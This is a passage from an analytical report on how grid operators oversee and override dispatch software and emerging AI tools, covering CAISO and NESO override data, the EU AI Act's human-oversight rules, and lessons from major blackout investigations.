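The scores measure how easily people can use the interface. A workload of zero probably means the tasks were easy and the operators were not under pressure. Viebahn and colleagues want the results to serve as a baseline for later versions, but no later version can improve on a workload of zero. The usability and workload scores also come from only three people, two of them picked for their skill, and Viebahn works for TenneT.

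The most important gap, as the researchers point out, is that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. It therefore provides no evidence on how often operators would catch an error, the quantity q in the earlier calculation about approval mode. The researchers could have tested this at the step where the operator chooses the forecast, by loading an outdated version without telling her and recording when she noticed. Every later screen would have looked normal, but the strategies would have fit the wrong weather.

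The operators in Viebahn and colleagues' study were not very familiar with AI and felt neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help them. Operators with that attitude may well check the tool's advice, although the researchers did not record how often operators followed it in their daily work.

### Three ways to overrule the market software in California

CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses market software to decide which plants run and at what output. The software's real-time runs include one every 15 minutes and one every five. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by CAISO's own market monitors, describes three ways operators intervene.

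An operator can block an instruction before it reaches a plant. This is close to veto mode, because the software's instructions take effect unless somebody stops them. The monitors cite faulty measurements as one reason for blocking. If a sensor wrongly reports that a plant is producing nothing, the software may try to start or stop units unnecessarily. The software also has trouble with pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill and release it later, because its model leaves out some of their characteristics.

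In 2025, operators blocked 12% more software instructions to start a plant, stop it or change its configuration than the year before. About 63% of the blocked instructions were to shut a plant down, probably to save money. Among neighbouring companies that share the real-time market, blocking rose by 75% in the Pacific Northwest and fell by 17% in the desert Southwest.

Operators can also issue their own orders, which CAISO calls exceptional dispatches, to meet reliability requirements that the day-ahead software does not cover. Energy from these orders made up 0.41% of the electricity that customers used in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. Of that energy, 59% came from plants that operators had told to start or stay on at their lowest output, largely to support voltage.

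Operators' use of energy from plants priced above the market price more than doubled. The main reason they logged was the testing of new plants, which had not yet submitted any prices, so the increase does not necessarily mean that operators trusted the software less.

The third kind of intervention changes the software's inputs. An operator who expects demand to rise faster than forecast, or solar output to fall faster, can add megawatts to the demand figure, and the software then finds the cheapest way to supply the larger amount. In the five-minute runs, the average adjustment peaked at about 430 megawatts, between 6 and 7 in the evening. In the 15-minute runs, some adjustments on 14 and 15 March 2025 were 2,500 megawatts or more, when solar output was unusually low.

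A count of rejected recommendations would miss these adjustments, because the operator changes the software's demand forecast and then accepts everything it proposes. If she adds 1,000 megawatts that customers turn out not to need, the software will start plants and buy power unnecessarily. CAISO reported in its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) that better market processes had reduced the adjustments and lowered costs. The monitors found that the five-minute adjustments were about the same as in 2023 and 2024, so the improvement was probably in the runs that look further ahead.

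The extra cost of exceptional dispatch was about $8.4 million in 2025, slightly less than the year before. Part of this cost arises because CAISO may pay a plant more than the market price when an operator calls on it, whereas the neighbouring companies pay the market price for the same kind of order.

### How Britain counts skips

NESO, which balances Great Britain's grid, publishes a different measure. In NESO's *Skip rates*, a skip is an instruction at a higher price than an alternative the control room could have used. The skip rate compares operators' choices with the price order:

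skip rate = cheaper energy passed over / all energy accepted for balancing

NESO calculates the skip rate for every five-minute period. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for the industry, gives an example. The control room needs 5 megawatt-hours, and plants offer energy in blocks of 1 megawatt-hour, numbered from the cheapest up. Operators accept blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The cheapest choice would have been blocks 1 to 5, so they skipped blocks 3 and 4, and the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%.

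Suppose the plant offering block 3 was already on standby to correct the grid's frequency, and operators accepted one of the expensive blocks to get another plant ready for the same duty. NESO then removes both blocks from the calculation. This leaves 4 megawatt-hours needed and only block 4 skipped, so the rate falls to 25% although the operators' actions are the same.

NESO applies six rounds of exclusions, removing, for example, plants that take a long time to start and actions to relieve congestion. According to the slides, before any exclusions operators skipped 14.5 terawatt-hours of cheaper energy and accepted 22.6, so the skipped energy equaled 64% of the accepted energy. After all six rounds, 1.4 and 3.8 terawatt-hours remain, or 37%. A skip rate therefore means little unless its author names the exclusions.

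Dyke (2026), who directs NESO's system operations, reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December on NESO's usual measure, which stops one round earlier. Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, report 29 to 31% for each month from January to May 2026 and attribute the improvement to better control-room tools. NESO estimates that the rate cannot fall below about 21% in practice, and in January 2026 it proposed a target of about 30%.

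These percentages can't be compared directly with California's much smaller 0.41%, because California divides by all the electricity customers use and Britain divides only by the energy used for balancing. On the usual measure, British operators passed over about 2 terawatt-hours of cheaper energy, which is under 1% of Great Britain's annual consumption.

A skip is not necessarily an override. NESO counts a skip when an operator accepts the software's recommendation of a plant that is out of price order, but not when she rejects the software's advice and picks a cheaper plant. The figures measure how far operators and software together depart from the price order, and cannot be used to separate their contributions.

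### Why operators pass over cheaper plants

LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), from the consultants' first examination of the question for NESO, found that some skips met other needs of the system but that "many are unexplained". NESO then investigated 25 possible causes and published the results in *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*. It called a cause strong if, for example, it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points, and weak if it changed the rate by less than half a point.

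| Possible cause | Effect on skips |
|---|---|
| Plants on duty to correct frequency | Strong |
| Plants under contract as reserve | Strong |
| Accepting dearer plants in another zone | Strong |
| Advice from the older dispatch software | Moderate |
| Features of the new dispatch software | Moderate |
| Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate |
| Keeping spare capacity for the evening peak | Moderate |
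| Which operator makes the decision | Weak |
| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak |

The skip rate hardly depends on who is at the desk, so skips do not seem to be mainly a matter of cautious or stubborn individuals. NESO says this part of the analysis has clear limitations, and the relationship was somewhat stronger for people with few shifts in the data. Operators may also share habits that a comparison between individuals would not detect. The software's own advice matters more than who is at the desk, and so does the way the control room divides its needs between zones, which NESO classes as operational discretion.

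The number of instructions also limits how much thought operators can give to each one. By Dyke's count, operators issued more than 200,000 in June 2026, or one every 13 seconds on average. NESO's new dispatch software, the Open Balancing Platform, can send hundreds at once with a single command. In effect, the operator approves the whole batch and cannot consider every battery in it. According to an independent review for NESO, the complexity of operators' work "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity".

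NESO has also given operators a display that shows when skips occur and trained them to avoid skips. This could help operators notice cheaper plants, but it could also encourage them to follow the price order when they have a good reason not to. NESO acknowledges in its slides that a lower skip rate does not guarantee a lower cost.

### Whether overrides add cost or safety

Skips cost NESO about £2.9 million a month in 2025 compared with following the price order. That was 3.5% of its spending on balancing energy. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) used data supplied by NESO and exactly reproduced its total of £26.56 million for January to September.

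LCP Delta considered the figure too high for the actions it covers. The calculation assumes that operators know in advance how much energy they will need, and it treats each five-minute period separately. A two-hour battery that is available and cheap throughout a six-hour evening can therefore be counted as skipped for all six hours, though it could have run for only two without recharging. NESO tested a limit of three full cycles a day and found it made little difference, so assuming perfect foresight may be the larger problem.

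However, the figure leaves out every action that operators took to relieve congestion. LCP Delta rated this omission as highly important, and battery owners complain mainly about these actions. *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints* (Green, 2024) reports that a group of battery companies wrote to the government in 2024, saying that skips during congestion were "holding back investment and driving up consumer bills".

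NESO replies that choosing the cheapest battery can be expensive. In a hypothetical case, a battery in Scotland has sold 50 megawatt-hours for delivery at 17:00, but the lines to England are full. NESO must get someone in Scotland to produce less and buy the same amount in England, at £110 per megawatt-hour. The battery would pay NESO £75 per megawatt-hour to be released from delivering, and a Scottish gas plant would pay £70. The net cost to NESO is £1,750 with the battery and £2,000 with the gas plant, so the price order favours the battery.

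But the battery is still full afterwards. At 18:00 it sells the same energy again, and NESO has to buy it out again. If the congestion lasts six hours, this could cost £10,500. If NESO had turned down the gas plant at 17:00 instead, the battery would have emptied itself and caused no further trouble until it recharged. The operator who skips the battery therefore makes the better decision, even though in the data the skip looks like a mistake.

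The industry calls this repetitive re-trading. NESO estimates that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025, more than the roughly £35 million a year it estimates for all the skips in its calculation. Kirk Wilson and colleagues describe the battery owners' behaviour as a rational response to the market's incentives. In *Government must end battery rip-off and take control to lower bills*, the trade union Prospect calls batteries a "cash cow" for private investors. *UK: NESO looks to tackle BESS repetitive re-trading* (Critchley, 2026) reports that a licence condition already limits the profit that owners can make this way.

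NESO also admits that its operators have handled these cases inconsistently, which makes it hard for battery owners to plan. Its simplest proposal is a rule that operators turn down power plants before storage wherever power cannot get out of a region. The rule would reduce operators' discretion and would sometimes be wrong, for example when congestion is about to end and the battery would have no chance to sell again. NESO also considered software that would estimate the cost of re-trading for each decision, but concluded that current technology cannot predict the market's behaviour in real time. It consulted on its options until 26 November 2026.

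The trend also gives both sides some support. Batteries' skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Kirk Wilson and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant in 2026 up to May, and in September the analytics company Modo Energy published *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026*. The rate may have fallen during 2025 and risen again in the summer of 2026.

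The dispute over operator overrides is only about their cost. Nobody has published an estimate of how many outages or near misses operators in Britain or California prevented by departing from the cheapest plan. The cost of keeping a plant running for voltage support is recorded, but a voltage collapse that this may have prevented does not appear in any data. To estimate the benefit, a grid company could replay a sample of overridden plans in its simulator and count how many would have broken the N−1 rule or a voltage limit. Choosing the sample would be easier in California, which logs operators' reasons for overriding.

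### Where AI is running

Control rooms have mostly used newer kinds of AI, such as language models, for paperwork and alarms. CAISO and the software company OATI have built a tool that uses a language model to help process requests for planned maintenance. This is a sensible place to start because the work is laborious and staff usually have days to spot a mistake. They have to read every request and check it against others, since taking two lines out on the same day might leave the grid unable to survive another failure.

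CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes the tool as a pilot that still has to meet performance targets. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, an industry conference announcement, goes further and describes deployment in an operating environment. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), OATI says it has deployment experience, but it sells the product. None of these sources describes a language model that switches lines or dispatches plants.

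US government laboratories are developing tools that support operators' decisions more directly. NREL's eGridGPT analyses procedures, suggests actions and tests them in a simulated copy of the grid. The operator then decides whether to act. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard from the same laboratory that runs an AI model on local computers, so grid data would not have to leave the company. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind lets an engineer request studies in ordinary language and passes the calculations to conventional solvers. Its developers tested it on standard test grids.

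Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has gone furthest in shifting authority from operators to a tool. Its "Optimizer" used to advise operators on when to activate control energy, the reserve that corrects imbalances between supply and demand. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into what the company calls a "fully automated autopilot", whose recommendations go directly into operations. The project team aimed for the highest possible usage rate, which has a weakness as a measure of success because every justified intervention by an operator lowers it.

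| Tool | Kind of software | Status | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (TenneT) | Search, described as AI | In live use | Advisory |
| Optimizer (Swissgrid) | Apparently optimisation | In live use | Automatic |
| Market software (CAISO) | Optimisation | In live use | Close to veto mode |
| Open Balancing Platform (NESO) | Optimisation | In live use | Approval of whole batches |
| Maintenance requests (CAISO and OATI) | Language model | Pilot, moving into use | Advisory, no control of equipment |
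| eGridGPT and alarm dashboard (NREL) | Language model and other AI | Research | Advisory |
| GridMind (Argonne) | Language model with solvers | Demonstration | None over a real grid |

In these examples, conventional software has the most authority. This fits the history of relays and restoration software, which also gained authority after years of predictable behaviour. Language models have no such record yet, and the same question can produce different answers on different days.

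### What the law requires for AI

The EU's AI Act is the main law that sets rules for human oversight of AI in electricity supply. It classes AI as high-risk if a company uses it as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
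- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A company that uses such a system must also give the task of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a system to act without a person approving each action, provided someone can follow what it is doing and stop it. The Act also lets oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. This is sensible for control rooms, where some actions cannot wait. But the article sets no standard for how often overseers must catch errors. A company could satisfy much of it with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still not know whether its operators would notice a wrong switching plan.

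It is also unclear which control-room tools the article covers. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and a tool that advises on congestion a day ahead may not fit that description. The Act also exempts AI that only prepares material for a person's assessment and poses no significant risk. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation from the legal definition of AI. Of the control rooms described here, only TenneT's is in the EU, and GridOptions might fall outside the rules on any of these grounds.

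The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply. Systems already in service by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for control rooms. NERC's mandatory standards put duties on grid companies and certified operators, whatever software they use. If an operator accepts a language model's advice and overloads a line, the company is responsible for the overload, just as it would be if she had worked out the switching by hand.

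## Blackout investigations and the rules on operator authority

After a large blackout, investigators use phone recordings, computer logs and relay records to reconstruct the sequence of events, often to the second. Their reports contain the most detailed evidence of what operators knew in an emergency, when they knew it and whether they used their authority. The cases below involved relays, alarm software and other conventional automation, not AI.

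### Ohio, August 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio cut power to tens of millions of people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the two governments' U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces it to the grid of FirstEnergy, the company that served Cleveland and Akron. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software got stuck on a single alarm and produced no more. The operators had no warning that the alarm system had failed, so the afternoon looked quiet to them.

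| Time | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stops | No one |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | The neighbouring company, AEP, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | Main alarm server fails, then its backup | FirstEnergy's computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and stays out | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor their reliability coordinator, MISO |
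| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and stays out | A tree-trimming crew; MISO sees a resulting overload and phones at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton stays out | AEP, which phones at 15:45 |
| About 15:45 | FirstEnergy's shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system | FirstEnergy's control room |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

The rest of FirstEnergy's computer system was still collecting correct measurements. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the screens for open lines, although the server failures slowed some screens from refreshing every few seconds to refreshing every 59 seconds. The stuck alarm program moved unchanged onto the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and their checks looked normal, but they did not ask the operators whether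 alarms were coming in.

The operators did receive information by phone, from neighbouring companies, power plants, customers and their own field staff, but they trusted their screens, which showed no trouble. "It's got to be in distribution, or something like that," one of them said at 15:41. Their confidence also misled AEP. After FirstEnergy told AEP for the second time that it had no sign of trouble on the Star–South Canton line, AEP decided to treat its own correct record of the trip as a fluke.

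MISO might have caught the problem, but around midday an analyst had stopped its grid-analysis software from running automatically in order to fix an error, then forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. A second data error then kept the software from working, and it did not return to normal until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

### How the price of waiting rose

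Losing the Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05 left FirstEnergy's grid unable to survive certain further failures. The rules gave the company 30 minutes, until 15:35, to correct that, but the Hanna–Juniper line tripped at 15:32. An operator who had known about the first failure immediately and used the whole allowance would have finished three minutes after the second. The allowance is based on the assumption that lines hold up to their limits, but three lines, including these two, hit trees while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits.

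The first attempt to relieve the Star–South Canton line was too slow. At 15:35 AEP asked its own reliability coordinator, PJM, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work. Most are for 25 to 50 megawatts, so staff were still checking why AEP needed so much when the line went out. The task force calculated that the cut would have done little anyway, because the line was mainly feeding local demand. Only disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron could have relieved it enough.

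The amount of load that operators would have had to shed grew quickly. The task force simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 and concluded that they would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line, though perhaps not of Star–South Canton, which already had a tree beneath it. After 15:41, preventing the loss of Sammis–Star would have taken a cut of 1,500 megawatts.

The task force is less clear about when it became too late. It writes in one place that a large load cut might already have made no difference by 15:46, and in another that cutting 1,500 megawatts at any time before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. The two statements may differ because FirstEnergy had little physical ability to cut load quickly. It could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its plan for rotating outages depended on calling out staff to switch by hand. NERC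 afterwards ordered the company to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes. With that ability, an operator could have decided as late as about 15:55. Without it, her authority to cut load was of little use by the time she knew a cut was needed.

### Italy, September 2003: the wrong request

Six weeks later, Italy lost power because of two line failures in Switzerland. At 03:01:42 on 28 September, a heavily loaded Swiss line, the Lukmanier, short-circuited to a tree. Its flow moved to other lines, and a second one, the San Bernardino, rose to about 110% of its limit. UCTE, then the association of Europe's transmission companies, estimates in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the second line could carry this load for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know that.

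The lone operator on shift at ETRANS, the body that coordinated the Swiss grids, had a checklist for this failure. Under it, he was supposed to phone the control room in Rome and ask it to stop the pumps at Italy's pumped-storage plants, which were using about 3,500 megawatts. Rome could have done that in about five minutes. Instead, the Swiss first tried to reconnect the Lukmanier line. When ETRANS phoned at 03:11, it asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy complied by 03:21, but the San Bernardino line was still overloaded. It hit a tree at 03:25:21, and about 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of Europe. The Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later.

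The 15 minutes allowed after the first failure ended at 03:16:42. Rome needed five minutes to stop the pumps, so the request had to be made by 03:11:42. The call began at 03:10:47, and the right request would have met that deadline by less than a minute. If UCTE's limit is calculated from the highest current recorded on the line, it falls to 13 minutes, and the call was already a minute late. The line lasted more than eight minutes beyond the 15, so stopping the pumps at 03:16 would probably have saved it.

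Trying to reconnect the line first was normal. This usually works after a short circuit to a tree, because the arc burns the branch away. This time an automatic device blocked the breakers from closing because the voltages at the two ends were 42 degrees apart in phase, above its limit of 30. The device protects nearby generators from a violent jolt. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, argue in their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) that the Swiss companies could have predicted this with a simple calculation the day before, and that the attempts used up nine minutes.

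The parties never agreed on who was at fault. SFOE, the Swiss federal energy office, wrote that ETRANS asked for the reduction immediately, although nine minutes had passed, and that Italy was too slow. AEEG and CRE answer that Italy cut its imports by 425 megawatts, more than ETRANS had asked, but that the relief was spread over all the lines into Italy and little of it reached the San Bernardino. These explanations can both be partly right. UCTE calculated that a cut of 300 megawatts within the 15 minutes might have been enough, assuming cool air, a light wind and properly trimmed trees.

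The grid operator also had less authority in Switzerland than in Italy or France. Seven companies owned the Swiss grid, and ETRANS could not switch their lines itself. ETRANS told UCTE that its operators had the authority they needed, but AEEG and CRE doubted that it could have ordered Swiss plants to change their output quickly enough. ETRANS also could not give orders to the control room in Rome. The Italian pumps were routinely stopped on request, but the two sides had no formal agreement about this.

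### Eleven minutes in the US Southwest

On 8 September 2011, a single 500-kilovolt line tripped during maintenance work. Its power moved to the lower-voltage lines beneath it, which overloaded equipment and lowered voltages. The cascade took 11 minutes and left 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, some for up to 12 hours, according to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*, a presentation by a FERC engineer (Mirheydar, 2012).

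The operator in the earlier time calculation needed the same eleven minutes to clear one overload on her own grid, with a remedy that worked the first time. That is about a third of the 30 minutes that the rules allow after a failure. The operators in 2011 also had to understand a disturbance that was crossing several companies' networks. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012), the official investigation found that companies could not see neighbouring grids in real time and had not updated their models of those grids for the next day's studies. It also found that they had not consistently recognised that equipment below 100 kilovolts could endanger the high-voltage network.

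A grid that collapses after losing one line did not meet the N−1 rule beforehand. The best time to act was therefore before the line tripped, when operators had time to change plant output. But they could not have learned that they needed to from a model that misrepresented the neighbouring grids. Lack of authority matters less here than lack of information. Each company had the right to act on its own grid, but no operator could see enough of the others' grids to know which action would help.

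### Iberia, April 2025: steps that calmed one problem and fed another

High voltages caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The panel that investigated it for ENTSO-E had 49 members, including representatives of regulators, and its chairs came from two transmission companies that the blackout had not affected. The causes it lists include rapid drops in generators' output and differences in how companies regulated voltage.

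According to the panel's earlier factual account, power and voltage on the grid oscillated between 12:03 and 12:07 and again between 12:19 and 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded with steps that included reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. The oscillations died down, but these steps raised the voltage because lightly loaded lines push it up. Shortly after 12:32, generators' own protection systems began disconnecting them automatically. Each loss raised the voltage further, and the grid had collapsed before 12:34.

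In the Iberian blackout, operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second swing and the start of the cascade. That was long enough to switch equipment that lowers voltage, where it was available, but too short to start a large power station. It is less clear whether anyone could have recognised in that time that voltage had become the main danger. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, a trade-press summary of the final report, lists poor visibility of small generators among the root causes, along with failures in voltage control and protection settings. Operators cannot allow for thousands of small solar plants that are about to disconnect if they have no measurements from them.

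The Iberian blackout also shows that the remedy for Ohio does not suit every emergency. Cutting off customers was right around Cleveland, where lines were overloaded and voltage was low. When voltage is already too high, cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines and raises voltage further. An operator with full authority to cut load therefore still needs to know which of these problems the grid has.

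### When relays and remedies spread a failure

A relay disconnected Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy's last important line, because the voltage was low and the current high, not because the line had touched a tree. Relays measure the same conditions during a short circuit, but there was none. Over the next minutes, many lines outside Ohio tripped in the same way. Their relays had a long-reaching "zone 3" setting, or a shorter-range setting adjusted to behave like one, and responded to overloads as if they were faults. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the speed of this tripping helped spread the blackout far beyond Ohio. Within seven minutes of the loss of Sammis–Star, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

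The relays worked as engineers had set them to and protected lines and generators from damage. But the assumption that low voltage and high current always mean a fault was wrong.

The 2011 cascade included a remedial action scheme and another automatic scheme, called "Safety Net", that separated two parts of the grid. Troutman Energy Report lists a failure to study and coordinate such schemes among the official findings. A scheme may be sensible for the equipment it protects but still harm the grid when several operate within the same few minutes. Operators cannot plan around a scheme if they do not know it is about to disconnect plants.

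Automatic devices that disconnect pumps and customers stabilized Italy's grid in 1993, but similar devices failed to do so in 2003. In May 1993 most of the country was cut off from the rest of Europe and was short of 4,100 megawatts. The devices steadied the frequency at about 48.8 hertz. In 2003 they held it near 49 hertz for a short time, but then more power plants tripped, the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, and the grid collapsed. UCTE attributes the difference mainly to instability during the 2003 separation, which pulled down voltage in northern Italy and tripped plants before the devices could restore the balance. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also discusses faults in the automatic procedure.

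Operators can also spread a failure. On 4 November 2006, operators at the German company E.ON Netz had switched off a line over a river so that a cruise ship could pass, and another line near Landesbergen was close to its limit. They joined two sections of a substation, expecting this to reduce the current on that line by about 80 amperes, but they were in a hurry and did not simulate the step first. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line tripped at once. Europe's grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. Software that tested each switching step before carrying it out would have caught this mistake, which supports having machines check operators' actions as well as the more usual reverse.

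The Ohio evidence also supports more automation in one respect, because FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to disconnect customers when voltage fell. Such a scheme would have worked even with the alarms frozen and the operators unaware. The task force supported NERC's order that every region study where these schemes would help, and asked that operators receive written guidance on when the schemes act.

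### Who may cut off customers

The task force found that in August 2003 operators at FirstEnergy, MISO and other companies had the authority to shed load, and under NERC's policies the responsibility to do so when nothing else would keep the grid secure. It attributed this authority to the operators themselves, not to their managers, so a FirstEnergy operator did not need permission to cut off power to part of Cleveland.

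MISO's authority was less certain. The task force lists MISO's staff among those with authority, but writes elsewhere that MISO lacked clear responsibility and authority for the action it would have needed to take that day. NERC ordered MISO to check its agreements with member companies, including whether it could direct them to shed load. A MISO operator unsure of this during an emergency might reasonably have phoned with a request rather than an order.

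One of the two task force recommendations that bear directly on authority asked legislators and regulators to protect operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, and to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of operator failure. The concern is reasonable, because customers who lose power can blame the operator, who has no blackout to show that cutting them off was necessary. But the task force wrote only that operators "may hesitate" without such protection, and none of the events it describes in the FirstEnergy control room shows anyone holding back for fear of a lawsuit. The operators there did not know that they had an emergency, so legal protection would not have changed what they did.

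The other recommendation, that NERC define normal, alert and emergency conditions and spell out who may do what in each, fits the events better. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency, even after its shift supervisor said that they seemed to be losing the system. The alert stage is useful because nobody can sustain an emergency level of attention through every shift. It signals when operators need to concentrate, while there is still time for simple remedies.

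NERC's 2003 policies were not legally binding, but its reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007. The standards now require each transmission company to act to keep its part of the grid reliable, either by its own switching or by instructing others. Power plants and distribution companies must obey these instructions, including requests to change a plant's output, unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

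The regulators AEEG and CRE called Europe's rules in 2003 a gentlemen's agreement. Each company judged its own compliance, which led to a dispute over whether the Swiss grid had met the N−1 rule. UCTE said it had, because stopping Italy's pumps would have made the grid secure again. AEEG and CRE said it had not, because UCTE's own rules let a company count on a neighbour's help only if the neighbour had agreed beforehand. The regulators have the better argument, because the operator had 15 minutes at three in the morning to get the neighbour's consent and could not be sure of getting it.

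In 2017, the EU replaced the voluntary rules with binding regulations. They define five states for a grid (normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration), require companies to prepare remedial actions for likely failures, and require neighbouring companies to coordinate actions that affect them both. Transmission companies can also have customers disconnected manually to stop an emergency from spreading. Switzerland, where the Italian blackout began, is outside the EU, so its transmission company takes part under agreements.

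All these rules, like the override that the EU AI Act requires, concern the right to act, and they cannot give operators information that their tools do not show.

### Whether operators use their authority in time

In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to act but did not use it, and their training had not prepared them to. They held NERC certificates, but they had trained on the job, without a simulator, and had never been through a major disturbance. The operator who controlled voltage sat across the hall from those who ran the transmission lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. NERC later required at least five days of emergency training and drills a year.

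Other operators have acted in time. On the evening of 8 September 2000, the same two Swiss lines that failed in 2003 went out 25 minutes apart. Lines from France to Italy became so overloaded that their protection would have disconnected them in 20 minutes, or ten in some cases. The Italian operators raised production by 1,800 megawatts, six times the reduction that ETRANS asked for in 2003, and the country stayed connected. In Ohio, operators cut 500 megawatts in June 2022 before a cascade could start.

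The event of 2000 also led France, Italy and Switzerland to set up a joint emergency procedure, under which their control rooms were to fax one another at once about trouble on the critical lines. The lesson had faded by 2003, when ETRANS sent its first fax to Rome at 04:34, more than an hour after Italy had gone dark, and its first to the French control room at 06:29.

Nobody has published a rate for how often operators cut load in time when they need to. Calculating one would require a list of occasions on which cutting load was the right decision, including those that go unreported because operators cut nothing and the grid happened to survive.

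### What case reports cannot show

Investigators write long reports about blackouts and short ones, if any, about emergencies that operators handled well. Suppose operators face 200 dangerous line failures in a decade and mishandle two. Investigators would write two long reports on human failure, just as they would if operators had mishandled two of only four. The reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often operators fail.

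Studying only blackouts also affects the patterns that people find. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared several blackouts and found that each began with a rather trivial event, such as a tree touching a line, which other problems then made worse. Similar sequences probably occur on many days without causing a blackout. In 2000, for example, a double line failure on a heavily loaded grid led only to a frequency deviation and some urgent phone calls. Researchers who study only blackouts cannot identify what separates them from cases like this.

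Hindsight is a second difficulty. The calls to FirstEnergy are damning when read in a row in the task force's account, but the operators received them over more than an hour, among calls from customers and plants, on a hot afternoon when low voltage seemed normal. The task force needed thousands of hours to match its model of the grid to the recorded conditions. Some decisions that turned out badly were sensible at the time. At 15:42, when FirstEnergy's operators finally told the computer staff that the alarms were dead, they discussed a complete restart and decided against it because it would have left them with even less information during a crisis. A complete restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

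Blackout records can be ambiguous or incomplete. One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If he wrote it then, he knew about the failure for an hour and a half and told nobody, which would make it a failure of communication. If he wrote it later, using the time of the last alarm he had received, the usual account of a hidden failure stands. The task force could not establish when he wrote it. In Italy, investigators could not establish what ETRANS told Rome at 03:11, although the argument over blame depends on it. In Iberia, according to Digital Substation, there were too few of the fast recorders that track oscillations to fully reconstruct the minutes before the blackout.

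Investigators also have interests. UCTE's committee included representatives of the five companies involved, although its chairman and four other experts came from countries that were not directly involved. AEEG and CRE began a joint inquiry with SFOE, which wanted the grid companies to take part. The two regulators thought this would compromise the inquiry's independence, so they refused and continued without SFOE. The Swiss companies then declined to give them data. AEEG and CRE had a stake too, since they ended by suggesting that regulators check whether companies follow the rules. The Swiss SFOE blamed Italy. ENTSO-E's 2025 panel also had chairs from unaffected companies, and it included regulators. Its factual account, as quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E 'Factual Report' on 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'*, states that it does not assign responsibility to anyone, which makes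 it easier for companies to hand over records but leaves open who should have acted.

Every claim that an action would have prevented a blackout comes from a simulation. The finding that cutting 1,500 megawatts in Ohio would have been enough assumes that the cut happens instantly and in the right place. An operator would have had to notice the danger, choose the districts and open the breakers, and none of the investigators tested how long that takes. They could do so by replaying the records in a training simulator for operators from other companies who don't know how the afternoon ended. If most of them also missed that the alarms had failed, the fault would lie mainly in the design of the control room, but if most noticed within ten minutes, it would lie closer to FirstEnergy's training.
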